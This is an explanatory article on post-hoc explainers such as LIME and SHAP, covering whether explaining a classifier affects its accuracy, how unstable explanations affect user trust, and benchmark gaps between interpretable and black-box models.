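# Post-hoc explanations of classifiers: whether they cost performance, and how unstable explanations affect user trust

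## Background: how LIME and SHAP explain a prediction, and what is meant by performance, instability and trust

A classifier is a trained model that assigns an input to a category, such as "will default" or "will not default" for a loan applicant. Many accurate classifiers are too complicated to read directly, so people use a post-hoc explainer, a procedure they run after training to find out why the classifier gave a particular prediction. LIME and SHAP are among the most widely used. Both are model-agnostic, meaning they work with any classifier because they need only its inputs and outputs. Both produce a feature attribution, which gives each feature of the input, such as income or debt, a number for its contribution to a single prediction.

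*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which SHAP gives two different explanations for the same prediction. A credit classifier, trained on a German dataset of about a thousand applicants, predicts with high confidence that an applicant called Alice is a bad risk, and she doesn't get the loan. SHAP ranks the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan as the top three features. When SHAP is run again on the same classifier and the same application, the top three are instead her savings, the status of her checking account and her credit history.

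This raises two questions. The first is whether explaining a classifier in this way reduces its performance. The usual answer is no, because the explainer doesn't change the classifier. The second is whether people who see such shifting explanations trust the explanation less, the classifier less, or neither, which only evidence about people can settle. Both questions are ambiguous because "performance", "instability" and "trust" can each mean several things, and it helps to know first what the explainers do.

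### LIME

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME relies on the idea that a classifier can be very complicated overall and still behave fairly simply near a single input. One of their examples is a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". LIME explains that classifier's prediction for a single post in five steps.

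1. It makes a large number of variations of the post (5,000 in one of their timing tests) by deleting words at random.
2. It runs the classifier on every variation and records the probability of, say, "Atheism".
3. It weights each variation by its closeness to the original post. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two and σ sets how fast the weight falls off.
4. It fits a linear model to the weighted results, using at most K words. A regression method called Lasso, which pushes most coefficients to zero, picks the K words, and ordinary least squares then sets their coefficients.
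5. It reports those coefficients as the explanation. A large positive one means that the word pushed this prediction towards "Atheism".

For images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words. For a loan application it makes up applicants with altered figures.

In the newsgroup example, the classifier was right on 94% of posts outside its training data, but the words LIME identified included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class, so the classifier had relied on a coincidence in the dataset.

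How far one can believe such a list depends on its fidelity, which is how well the explanation reflects what the classifier actually does. Step 4 is designed to achieve fidelity by minimising the weighted squared gap between the linear model's outputs and the classifier's. This fidelity is only local, so a word that matters for one post may not matter for the next. Even locally, the method can fail. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of patches will explain that, and if the classifier's output is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear model will fit it. Users can detect a poor fit by measuring the remaining gap.

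Step 1 introduces the randomness. Ribeiro and colleagues thought that the weighting made LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) calls LIME unstable by design because each run generates a different set of points. The weighting can reduce the effect of a strange point far from the input, but it doesn't reduce the randomness in which nearby points are drawn.

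### SHAP and the Shapley value

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), a year after LIME appeared. SHAP uses a formula from cooperative game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. SHAP treats the features as the participants and the prediction as the proceeds.

Suppose a classifier uses only income and debt, and gives an applicant a 0.80 probability of default. Its average output is 0.20 when neither feature is known (the baseline), 0.40 when only income is known, and 0.50 when only debt is known. Income's share of the rise from 0.20 to 0.80 depends on which feature is revealed first, so the Shapley value averages income's contribution over both orders.

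| Order of revealing | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 |
| Debt, then income | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The two values add up to 0.60, the difference between the prediction and the baseline. Alone, the features add 0.20 and 0.30, for a total of 0.50. The remaining 0.10 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley value splits it evenly between them.

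With more features the principle is the same. Write d for the number of features and v(S) for the classifier's average output when only the features in the set S are known. The Shapley value of feature i is then a sum over every set S that leaves i out:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. The second is what i adds to S.

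Lundberg and Lee showed that SHAP values are the only additive attribution with three properties together: the numbers sum to the prediction, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME's coefficients are not guaranteed to have these properties. The theorem applies to exact values, but in practice explainers mostly estimate them, so Alice's two lists can differ without contradicting it.

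One obstacle is the number of combinations, which doubles with every added feature, so Alice's application, with 16 features, has 65,536. The other is that a classifier can't run with a feature missing. To find the output "with income alone", SHAP keeps the applicant's income, fills in the debt from other people's records (the background data), runs the classifier on each completed application and averages the results. With 100 background records, trying every combination for Alice would take over six and a half million queries to the classifier. Hwang and colleagues allowed at most 1,024 combinations per explanation. Kernel SHAP, the model-agnostic version that Lundberg and Lee proposed, samples combinations and fits a weighted linear regression to the results, much as LIME does, but with weights chosen so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values.

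In the two-feature example, a new sample of background records can change the top reason. Suppose the new sample leaves the baseline at 0.20 but puts income alone at 0.46 and debt alone at 0.44. Income now gets 0.31 and debt 0.29, so income replaces debt as the top reason. The prediction is still 0.80, because it uses both of the applicant's own figures and nothing has to be filled in from the background records. Both attributions are calculated correctly. A Shapley value depends by definition on the choice of background data, so Hwang and colleagues describe such rival explanations as "internally valid".

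### Three senses of performance

When people say that a post-hoc explainer does not reduce performance, they nearly always mean predictive performance, or how often the classifier itself is right. They are comparing the classifier with an interpretable model, one simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree or a scoring rule. Lundberg and Lee described a tension between accuracy and interpretability, since the most accurate models on large datasets are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret. Post-hoc explainers are meant to avoid this tension by letting people keep the complicated classifier and explain it afterwards.

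Explanations also take computing time, because each one requires many runs of the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, and around ten minutes for one prediction of a large image network. Hwang and colleagues report about 24 hours on a single graphics processor to explain 9,000 credit cases once, or roughly ten seconds per applicant. Repeating each explanation five times to check for stability would take five times as long.

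Performance can also mean the accuracy of the decisions that people make with the classifier's help. A loan officer who sees a prediction with reasons attached may decide better or worse than one who sees only the prediction, even though the classifier is identical. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri et al., 2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, cites earlier work in which people trusted predictions more readily when given an explanation, often without looking at it carefully. Explanations could therefore make decisions less accurate without changing the classifier's accuracy.

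### Four ways in which an explanation can vary

"Unstable" is just as imprecise. An explanation can change when someone reruns the explainer, changes the input slightly, retrains the classifier, or switches to another explainer.

| Kind of variation | Classifier | Input | Explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun instability | same | same | same, run again |
| Input sensitivity | same | slightly different | same |
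| Update change | retrained | same | same |
| Method disagreement | same | same | different |

Alice's two lists are a case of rerun instability. Neither the classifier nor the application changed, so the difference must come from the explainer. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, points out in its online catalogue of evaluation metrics that an explainer with no random step can't have this problem. To measure it, researchers run the explainer several times and count how many of the explanations are identical, or compute how much each feature's weight varies. Hwang and colleagues also compare rankings, and found that in one credit setting two runs of SHAP put different features first in 43% of comparisons. Dembinsky and colleagues use "consistency" to mean getting the same explanation on every run. This property has had little attention. Of the 41 families of metrics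 that they drew from 362 publications, 18 directly measure fidelity and two measure consistency.

Input sensitivity means that two nearly identical applicants can get quite different explanations. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) measured it by dividing the size of the change in the explanation by the size of the change in the input, and searched near each input for the largest ratio they could find. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a simple linear classifier, but for a small neural network their explanations varied considerably between neighbouring points. In another test, they added slight noise to images of handwritten digits, and LIME's explanations changed dramatically while the classifier's probabilities barely changed.

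It's less clear that this is always a fault. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola themselves ask whether an explanation should hide the fact that a classifier relies on background noise, if that noise differs between images. They suggest it probably shouldn't when someone is debugging the classifier. For someone who wants to understand the thing the classifier is modelling, they would ask explanations to be steadier than the classifier itself. Measurement is also a problem, because LIME draws new variations at every call, so some of the difference between its explanations of two neighbouring inputs may be rerun instability.

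The ambiguity is worse with update change. When a bank retrains its classifier, an applicant who gets the same refusal before and after may get different reasons. The position paper *Position* (2026) describes image classifiers whose accuracy stays the same after further training while the attributions move to other parts of the picture. The paper argues that one attribution method alone can't show whether the classifier started using different evidence or the method merely reacted to new internal settings, and that any claim of stability has to name the method behind it. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) scores this kind of drift separately, based on the average change in the attributions from one version of the model to the next. A low score, which means the attributions changed a lot, could be a good sign if the classifier really does use different evidence and the explainer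 has detected that.

Method disagreement arises when LIME and SHAP give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Their numbers inevitably differ somewhat, because LIME's are the coefficients of a local linear model and SHAP's are shares of the prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 24 said the numbers aren't directly comparable. The data scientists count explanations as disagreeing when the top features differ, when their order differs, or when the signs differ, meaning that a feature pushes towards the prediction in one explanation and away from it in the other.

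### Trust in what, and measured how

After seeing both of her lists, Alice might lose trust in SHAP, in the classifier, or in both. Questionnaires can measure trust in each separately. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) applies a standard scale for trust in automation to explanations, so people rate statements such as "This explanation is reliable" and "This explanation is misleading". Other studies ask people to rate similar statements about the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues divide trust in the classifier into trusting a single prediction enough to act on it and trusting the model to behave reasonably once it is in use.

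Doubt about an explanation can easily spread to the classifier. One of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed had seen two explanations of the same prediction, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial and another in which it counted against denial. This person said one could trust the prediction with the first explanation but not with the second. Dembinsky and colleagues argue more generally that people can't tell with any confidence whether an odd explanation comes from a faulty explainer or a faulty classifier.

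The other distinction is between trust and reliance. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that later work still builds on, treat trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Researchers measure self-reported trust with questionnaires. Reliance is behaviour, and they measure it by how often people follow the classifier's prediction or, for numerical estimates, by how far people move from their own first guess towards the machine's. Someone who guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway.

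Studies that use "trust" for different things can seem to contradict each other when they don't. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples. Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews and found that certain explanations increased trust, which they measured as the share of cases in which people followed the machine's prediction. Cheng and colleagues found that explaining a university admissions algorithm had no effect on trust, which they measured with a survey scale.

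*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments on user trust, also found discrepancies between self-report and behaviour within several individual studies. Lee and See suggest that an operator may trust a system but lack the time to switch it on, or distrust it but be too busy to do without it. Operators' self-confidence also affects whether they rely on the system. So we can't conclude from lower ratings alone that unstable explanations will make people follow the classifier less, or from continued use that people are content.

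A higher trust score isn't always better, whichever measure a study uses. Lee and See recall the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew trusted a malfunctioning navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They contrast this with paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Trust should be calibrated, meaning that it rises and falls with the system's actual reliability. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, add that trust presupposes risk, and that the risk depends on who is trusting the system. A loan officer risks losing money on a bad loan, while an applicant risks being refused a loan they deserve. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers typically test calibration by varying how trustworthy the system is and checking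 whether users' reliance changes accordingly.

How often people follow a classifier doesn't show whether their trust is calibrated. Suppose a two-way classifier is right in 80 cases out of 100, and two users each follow it 80 times. One follows all the correct predictions and rejects all the wrong ones, and so is right every time. The other follows 60 correct predictions and all 20 wrong ones, and so is right in only 60 cases, fewer than the 80 they would get right by always following the classifier. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) therefore separate over-reliance, accepting wrong advice, from under-reliance, rejecting correct advice. They found 22 studies that measured this objectively. Most had people decide once on their own and again after seeing the advice, so that researchers could tell whether people had changed their minds or had already agreed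 with the classifier.

Less trust can be the right result. The newsgroup classifier was 94% accurate, but anyone who saw "Posting" and "Host" at the top of LIME's list had good reason to stop trusting it. People who see an explanation change between reruns have good reason to trust the explanation less, but the classifier's accuracy is unchanged. If they also stop following the classifier, they may discard good predictions, unless the explanation was their only means of catching bad ones.

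## The argument that explaining a finished classifier cannot change its predictions

The claim that post-hoc explanations cost no predictive performance follows from the definition of accuracy, so nobody needs an experiment to establish it. Write f for the trained classifier, and suppose there are n test cases, each with an input xᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ. Accuracy is the share of cases that f gets right:

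accuracy(f) = (number of cases where f(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / n

An explainer computes a separate function, E(f, x, s), where s is the random seed that fixes the variations LIME draws or the combinations SHAP samples. Neither E nor s appears in the formula for accuracy. The explainer runs f thousands of times, but running a finished classifier doesn't alter it, so its accuracy stays the same.

Two papers at the same 2016 workshop made versions of this argument. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) compared post-hoc explanations to the reasons people give for their own decisions, which may come from a different process than the decisions themselves. Lipton wrote that one advantage of such explanations is that they work on opaque models "without sacrificing predictive performance". In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued for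 keeping the explanation separate from the model, so that the model can be as complicated as the task requires. Their example was judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. A short set of rules cannot do this accurately because the vocabulary is too large, even ignoring negation. Later that year they wrote in *Nothing Else Matters* that model-agnostic explanations "avoid the need to trade off accuracy".

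Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) still make this claim in *Improving Explanations*. They write that SHAP, LIME and similar methods can explain a model "without impacting classification accuracy", but add that some of these methods may be less faithful to the model.

Ribeiro and colleagues claim more than the formula proves. The formula compares a classifier with the same classifier plus an explanation, and the difference is always zero. Ribeiro and colleagues instead compare a complicated classifier with the interpretable model that someone would otherwise have used. That difference depends on the task, and they accept that interpretable models are just as accurate in some applications.

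Even the narrow claim holds only if the classifier stays frozen, the decision is always f(x), and nobody feeds the explanation back into the classifier. If a loan officer reads the reasons and overrules the prediction, the decision is no longer f(x). If an engineer sees "Posting" and "Host" at the top of LIME's list, deletes those header words from the data and retrains, the result is a new classifier. Its accuracy may be lower on the old test posts, where those words predicted the label, and higher on posts from other sources.

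### Training or choosing a classifier for its explanations

Some researchers give up the frozen classifier on purpose. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, start from the complaint that if a post-hoc explanation of an ordinary model turns out badly, there is usually nothing one can do about it. Their method, ExpO, trains the model to be easier to explain. Ordinary training minimises the average prediction error over the training cases, and ExpO minimises

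average of [ prediction error + γ × R ]

where R is a penalty for poor explanations and γ sets its weight. To compute R for one training case, ExpO draws random points around it, runs the model on them, fits a linear model to the outputs and takes the mean squared gap between the two. This is close to the error LIME would make in explaining that case. The penalty pushes the model to behave more simply around each case, so that a linear explanation fits better.

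Accuracy hardly changed. On a dataset of hospital patients, a classifier that predicts death in hospital was right 83.0% of the time with ordinary training and 83.4% with ExpO, a difference within the margin of error. A version of the penalty that needs less computation, because it varies only one feature at a time, lowered accuracy to 82.0%. On seven datasets where the model predicts a number, the full penalty reduced the prediction error on three and left it about the same on the others. The explanations improved much more. The gap between explanation and model shrank by at least a quarter in most comparisons and often by more than half. Input sensitivity also fell. On the hospital data, the measured change in LIME's explanation between neighbouring patients dropped to about a fifth of its previous value.

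These results depend on the weight given to the penalty. Plumb and colleagues tried several weights for each dataset and kept the one that did best on held-out data. Their results therefore show that the penalty can often be applied without reducing accuracy, which is a weaker finding than that it never reduces accuracy. When they deliberately set the weight too high on a breast cancer dataset, LIME's error fell from 0.1 to 0.0035, but the classifier became less accurate.

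A demand for good explanations can also affect accuracy earlier, when someone chooses the model or its inputs. Rossberg and colleagues asked people how well they understood each feature in two datasets, one about customers leaving a phone company and one about detecting smokers from medical measurements. From the ten most predictive features, they kept the five that people understood best, then compared a classifier using those five with one using the five most predictive. They report that classification performance stayed high, but their method can exclude the most predictive feature if people find it hard to understand.

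Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, describes a less obvious case, in which a hospital requires a reliable statement of uncertainty with every prediction. The theory for producing such statements is better established for simple statistical models than for neural networks, so the hospital may end up with a simple model without anyone requiring one. If that model is less accurate, the demand for an explanation has reduced accuracy, even though no explainer was applied to a finished classifier.

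### Interpretability as a restriction on learning

Penalising, preferring or ruling out models all narrow the range of classifiers that training can produce. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) analysed how this restriction affects accuracy. Let H be the set of classifiers that a learning method could return, and let H_I be the subset that people judge interpretable, such as decision trees with at most five levels. They do not define "interpretable", because their reasoning holds for any subset of H chosen without looking at the training data. H_I could even be the set of classifiers that a simple linear model approximates well, which is roughly what ExpO aims for.

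The error of a learned classifier has two parts:

error = approximation error + estimation error

The approximation error is the lowest error that any classifier in the set achieves. The estimation error is the extra error from choosing a classifier using limited data. Restricting H to H_I can never reduce the approximation error, because every classifier in H_I is also in H. But it may well reduce the estimation error, because a smaller set offers fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the training data. The standard upper limit on estimation error is proportional to √(C/m), where C measures how flexible the set is and m is the number of training cases.

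Restricting the classifier to short decision trees can improve accuracy when data is scarce and lower it when data is plentiful. Suppose the best classifier in H is wrong in 10% of cases and the best short decision tree in 12%. With a small dataset, estimation error adds 8 points for H and 2 for the trees, so the learned classifiers are wrong in 18% and 14% of cases, and the restriction improves accuracy by 4 points. Now suppose there is a hundred times as much data and the estimation errors shrink to a tenth of their size, as the formula predicts. The error rates are then 10.8% and 12.2%, so the restriction lowers accuracy by 1.4 points.

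With plenty of data, there is a trade-off between interpretability and performance only if no interpretable classifier is nearly as good as the best one. Fazelpour counts a classifier as nearly as good if its error is within some small margin of the lowest. One can't assume in advance that no interpretable classifier meets this standard.

A restriction can also increase computing time even when it doesn't reduce accuracy. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule made of three lists of conditions, whose output is yes if every condition on at least one list holds. Such a rule is fairly easy to read, but under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can always find a good one. Every such rule is equivalent to one long list of conditions, each of the form "u or v or w", and an efficient method can learn those lists. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are up to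 64,000 such conditions. So a learner can find an accurate rule quickly if the rule can be one that hardly anyone could read.

The argument for post-hoc explainers is that they leave H unchanged. Fazelpour says that when an explainer is model-agnostic, meaning it works with any model, there is no worry about trading accuracy for interpretability, though worries about the reliability of the explanations remain.

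### Language models that explain before they answer

A language model can act as a classifier and write its own explanation. Each piece of text it produces depends on the text before it, so the order of the answer and the explanation matters. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes predict-then-explain systems, which give the answer first, from explain-then-predict systems, which use the explanation to reach the answer. If the explanation z comes first, the model computes f(x, z) instead of f(x), so the explanation can change the prediction and the argument no longer applies.

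An explanation that comes after the answer cannot change it. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) leaves answer-then-explain out of its performance tests for this reason, since the model gives its label first, just as it does with no explanation.

*Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both since overtaken by newer models, on 300 items from each of five datasets. The models had to classify each item and quote the passages that supported their answer, and the study tested both orders. GPT-4's accuracy was as follows.

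| Task | No explanation | Answer first | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 89.3% | 89.7% | 86.1% |
| Checking scientific claims (SciFact) | 84.3% | 87.0% | 83.3% |
| Spotting personal attacks (WikiAttack) | 77.7% | 79.0% | 74.3% |
| Comparing medical treatments (Evidence Inference) | 80.9% | 87.0% | 88.8% |
| Checking health claims (HealthFC) | 73.3% | 83.5% | 78.3% |

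In the first three rows, explaining after the answer made little difference, while explaining before it gave results about four or five points lower than answering first. This difference was statistically significant for reading comprehension, scientific claims and health claims. For Gemini, the difference was not significant on any dataset. Elbakian and Carton conclude that overall the order doesn't matter.

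The last two rows are harder to interpret because the explanation-first figures count only the items for which the model quoted the document correctly. GPT-4 failed to do so for 40% of the treatment comparisons and 15% of the health claims. If those were the harder documents, leaving them out would make the model look more accurate. In all the answer-first results, the prompt also had to ask for an explanation. Because the prompt is part of the input x, that request can change the answer even though the model is frozen.

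In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) changed only whether a model gave its answer or its explanation first, keeping the instructions the same. They tested two fairly small models that take both images and text, Qwen-VL and LLaVA. One task was to say whether a picture supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. For contradictions, Qwen-VL scored 79.2 with the explanation first and 52.1 with the answer first, on a scale to 100 that penalises both missed contradictions and false alarms. LLaVA did better with the answer first, scoring 75.6 against 62.4. Qwen-VL gave the same answer in both orders for only 58% of the contradiction cases. Replies with the explanation first broke the required format more often, which may have lowered some of those scores but can't explain why Qwen-VL scored much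 higher in that order. After further training on explanations in both orders, Qwen-VL scored 87.4 with the explanation first and 88.4 with the answer first, and gave the same answer 93.5% of the time.

*Induced Natural Language Rationales and Interleaved Markup Tokens Enable Extrapolation* (2022) reports an even larger effect, with accuracy falling from 95.2% to 30% when the output came before the explanation. The task required extrapolating beyond the examples, and the explanation described how to solve it, so the model probably needed that text to work out the answer. Accuracy can also fall when the answer comes first. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020), training models to write a label and then a reason produced different classifiers, which were somewhat less accurate than models trained to write only the label.

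An explanation generated after the answer does not change the answer, but it may have little to do with how the model reached it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that the model generates such an explanation in a separate computation, which is not guaranteed to draw on whatever drove the decision. The model could generate a plausible explanation from the answer alone.

### Rudin's objection: the price is fidelity

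In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who develops interpretable models, makes a similar objection to post-hoc explanation in general. She writes that "Explanations must be wrong". An explanation that matched everything the classifier computes would be the classifier and could replace it, so anything simpler must be inaccurate somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the classifier 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time. Someone who can't tell which cases those are can't trust the explanation or, in Rudin's view, the classifier.

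Even an explanation that matches a classifier's predictions can use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a linear model of its scores with race as an input, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so COMPAS could produce the same pattern without using race.

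That example is less of a problem for LIME and SHAP, which vary the inputs, so a feature that the classifier never uses should get a value of about zero. The claim that explanations must be wrong applies to a simple model meant to stand in for the classifier. An exact Shapley value isn't a copy of the classifier, so it can be correct even though it leaves out most of what the classifier does. Rudin would call such results "summaries of predictions", so part of the dispute is about the word "explanation".

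The 90% argument is harder to answer. In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro and colleagues admit that it is unclear how far from the input a LIME explanation still applies, or where within that region it is more or less accurate. In their position paper on model-agnostic methods, they also accept that a black box may be unacceptable where law or ethics requires exact explanations.

Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reply that an explanation can be useful without being complete. If the few features it names are enough to expose a fault, a fuller account might even make the fault harder to see. For example, LIME's short list for the newsgroup classifier left out nearly everything about how the classifier worked, but it showed that "Posting" mattered, which anyone could check by deleting the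 word and running the classifier again.

Their reply only partly supports LIME and SHAP, however. They concede that Rudin's worry about fidelity may hold for model-agnostic methods, and their evidence of faithful explanations comes from methods that use the model's internals. The point about purpose still applies to LIME and SHAP. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, suggest that post-hoc explanations could suit work such as drug discovery, where an experiment can test a hypothesis drawn from the explanation. A rejected loan applicant like Alice has no such test. She can't query the bank's classifier, so she can't find out which of her two lists to act on.

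*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes a milder version of Rudin's objection. It argues that post-hoc methods can succeed but aren't guaranteed to, because ordinary training optimises only for prediction, and that even a faithful explanation can be arbitrary.

### Stability and trust

The argument from the definition of accuracy works for every possible explainer, so it can't settle any of this, including how much E(f, x, s) changes with s. An explainer that picked three features at random would leave the classifier's accuracy unchanged, as SHAP does, but it would give Alice different reasons on nearly every run.

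The argument also doesn't establish whether people will trust the classifier. Lipton observes that if trust only meant confidence that a model performs well, an accurate enough model would be trustworthy and nobody would need explanations. People who ask for them evidently want something that accuracy doesn't measure, such as assurance that the model isn't biased or that it will still work when conditions change. An explanation can affect that kind of trust whether or not it is faithful. Lipton warns that developers who tune explanations to satisfy users may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones, much as admissions officers have cited "leadership" or "originality" for decisions that disguised racial or gender discrimination. Such explanations could make people trust a classifier more without making it more accurate.

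## Measured costs in model accuracy, computing time and people's decisions

Explaining a complicated classifier afterwards preserves its accuracy, but this is an advantage only if an interpretable model would have been less accurate, which is often not the case. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by Hand, then more than 15 years old, in which simple models often achieved over 90% of the predictive power of potentially far more complex models. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes a comparison on nearly 100 classification datasets, with tasks such as medical diagnosis and bankruptcy prediction. On almost 70% of them, a more transparent model could replace the black box without any loss of accuracy, while on the other 30% or so, some accuracy was lost.

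### How much accuracy an interpretable model gives up

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, compared the accuracy of black-box and interpretable models on two public-policy tasks. One was to predict which of about 1,000 Portuguese students would fail, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which of some 21,600 houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect. On each task they tuned three black-box models and four interpretable ones. The best black box, XGBoost, builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it, and was right 89% of the time on both tasks. Logistic regression, an interpretable model that adds up weighted features, was right 88% of the time on both. Bell and colleagues reported an unrounded gap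 of less than one percentage point.

The school can tutor only a quarter of its students, and the assessors can inspect only a quarter of the houses, so Bell and colleagues also measured how many of each model's positive predictions were correct among the quarter of cases with the highest scores. For the students, XGBoost and logistic regression tied at 77%. For the houses, 85% of those XGBoost flagged were really above the price threshold, compared with 78% for the best interpretable model, a decision tree, a gap that overall accuracy does not show.

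That lead doesn't show that black boxes in general perform better, because a random forest scored the same 78% as the tree. Bell and colleagues had also removed zip codes from the housing data, partly because zip codes correlate with race. Zip codes were always the most important features in their early models, so the gap might have been larger or smaller with them left in.

Larger benchmarks show how typical such gaps are. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) compared six models on 24 real two-class datasets from areas such as credit risk and health. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The table leaves out a second version of IAIML, Krishnamoorthy's own method, which did slightly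 worse than the one shown.

| Model | Type | AUC | Accuracy | Parts to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 0.909 | 87.9% | 3,051 |
| XGBoost | boosted trees | 0.908 | 87.4% | 1,674 |
| EBM | interpretable | 0.908 | 87.4% | 2,278 |
| RuleFit | interpretable, compact | 0.900 | 86.6% | 133 |
| IAIML-R | interpretable, compact | 0.900 | 86.8% | 140 |

The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) computes a separate curve for each feature, plus a grid for some pairs of features, and adds up the results. Anyone can plot the curve for a feature such as income and see how it affects the score. EBM performs about as well as the boosted trees, but a full EBM has over 2,000 table entries to look up (last column), more than the number of end points in XGBoost's trees. The models with about 130 or 140 rules and terms, which a person could plausibly read from start to finish, lose a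 little under one point of AUC and roughly a point of accuracy compared with LightGBM. Whether these datasets show a trade-off between interpretability and performance therefore depends on how short a model must be to count as interpretable.

Results on individual datasets also differ from the averages in ways that the theory predicts. On three small medical datasets, with 155, 303 and 768 patients, the better version of IAIML beat every other model by 0.5 to 1 point of AUC. Krishnamoorthy attributes this partly to the lower variance of a compact model on little data, which is the effect Dziugaite and colleagues described in their analysis of restricted learning. But an interpretable model can do very badly when its form doesn't fit the true pattern. On one artificial dataset, one version of IAIML couldn't build terms that suited the pattern and scored 0.710, while the other version scored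 0.997.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) also finds that a stricter model form loses more accuracy. It starts from additive models with one curve per feature and no feature pairs, then allows a feature's curve to change under simple conditions. On the classification datasets, this change closed a median of 31% of the gap between the plain additive model and XGBoost. Compared with an EBM that could use feature pairs, the new model was level on seven classification datasets, behind on three and ahead on none.

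### The gap to tabular foundation models

Boosted trees are no longer the most accurate option for tabular data, so a comparison with them understates how accurate a black box can be. Tabular foundation models are neural networks that learn from many tables in advance and can then make predictions for a new table without further tuning. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), by September 2026 every method in the top ten of a leading benchmark was either a tabular foundation model or a highly optimised automated system.

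That benchmark, *TabArena* (2025), ranks models with Elo scores, as in chess. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a lead of 400 points corresponds to winning 91% of comparisons. It also defines a second measure, which is how much lower the best method's error is than a given method's on each dataset, averaged over the datasets. *TabAbax* (2026) reports both measures for 99 methods on 51 datasets, 38 of them classification tasks. The results for the last four models in the table come from tuning each model and combining several versions of it.

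| Model | Elo | How much lower the best method's error is |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,359 | 17.8% |
| EBM (interpretable) | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear model (interpretable) | 988 | 33.8% |

LightGBM leads EBM by 156 Elo points, so it should win about 71% of the time. Kumo-Tabular leads EBM by 703 points and should win about 98% of the time. Elo measures how often a model wins but not by how much, so the last column is more useful for judging the size of the difference. If EBM has an AUC of 0.90 on some dataset, its error is 0.10, and a method with 20.6% less error has an AUC of about 0.92. That two-point gain is modest for one applicant, but it would matter to a bank with a million applicants.

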